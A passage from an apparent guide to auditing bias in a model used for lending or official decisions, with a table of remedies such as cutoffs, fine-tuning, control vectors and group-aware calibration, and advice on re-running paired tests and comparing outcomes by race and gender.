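|---|---|---|
| Delete details that change the answer in paired tests and have no bearing on the case | No | Whether other details still have the same effect |
| Drop unnecessary criteria, or move the cutoff for everyone | No | Defaults, or wrong charges, in each group |
| Add a short instruction | No | Names and dialect, and the number of refusals |
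| Add ordinary solved cases or fine-tune, using labels the auditor trusts | No | Accuracy in each group |
| Adjust a proxy | No, only in training | Whether all the fields together reveal the group |
| Correct the model's answers | Usually an estimate | How often the estimate is wrong, and for whom |
| Add a control vector | Yes, in the version tested | Which group's results moved |
| Use separate cutoffs or group-aware calibration | Yes | Legality, before anything else |

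After each change, the auditor should repeat the paired tests with several signals and measure the gaps again on cases that were not used to choose the remedy. Two identical runs will show how much of any improvement is noise. The auditor should also list the people who received a different decision and group them by race, by gender, and by both together, because a gap can shrink when one group gains or when another loses. If an unjustified gap remains after every remedy the law allows, the lender or office can test a conventional model on the same cases or leave the decision to a person.
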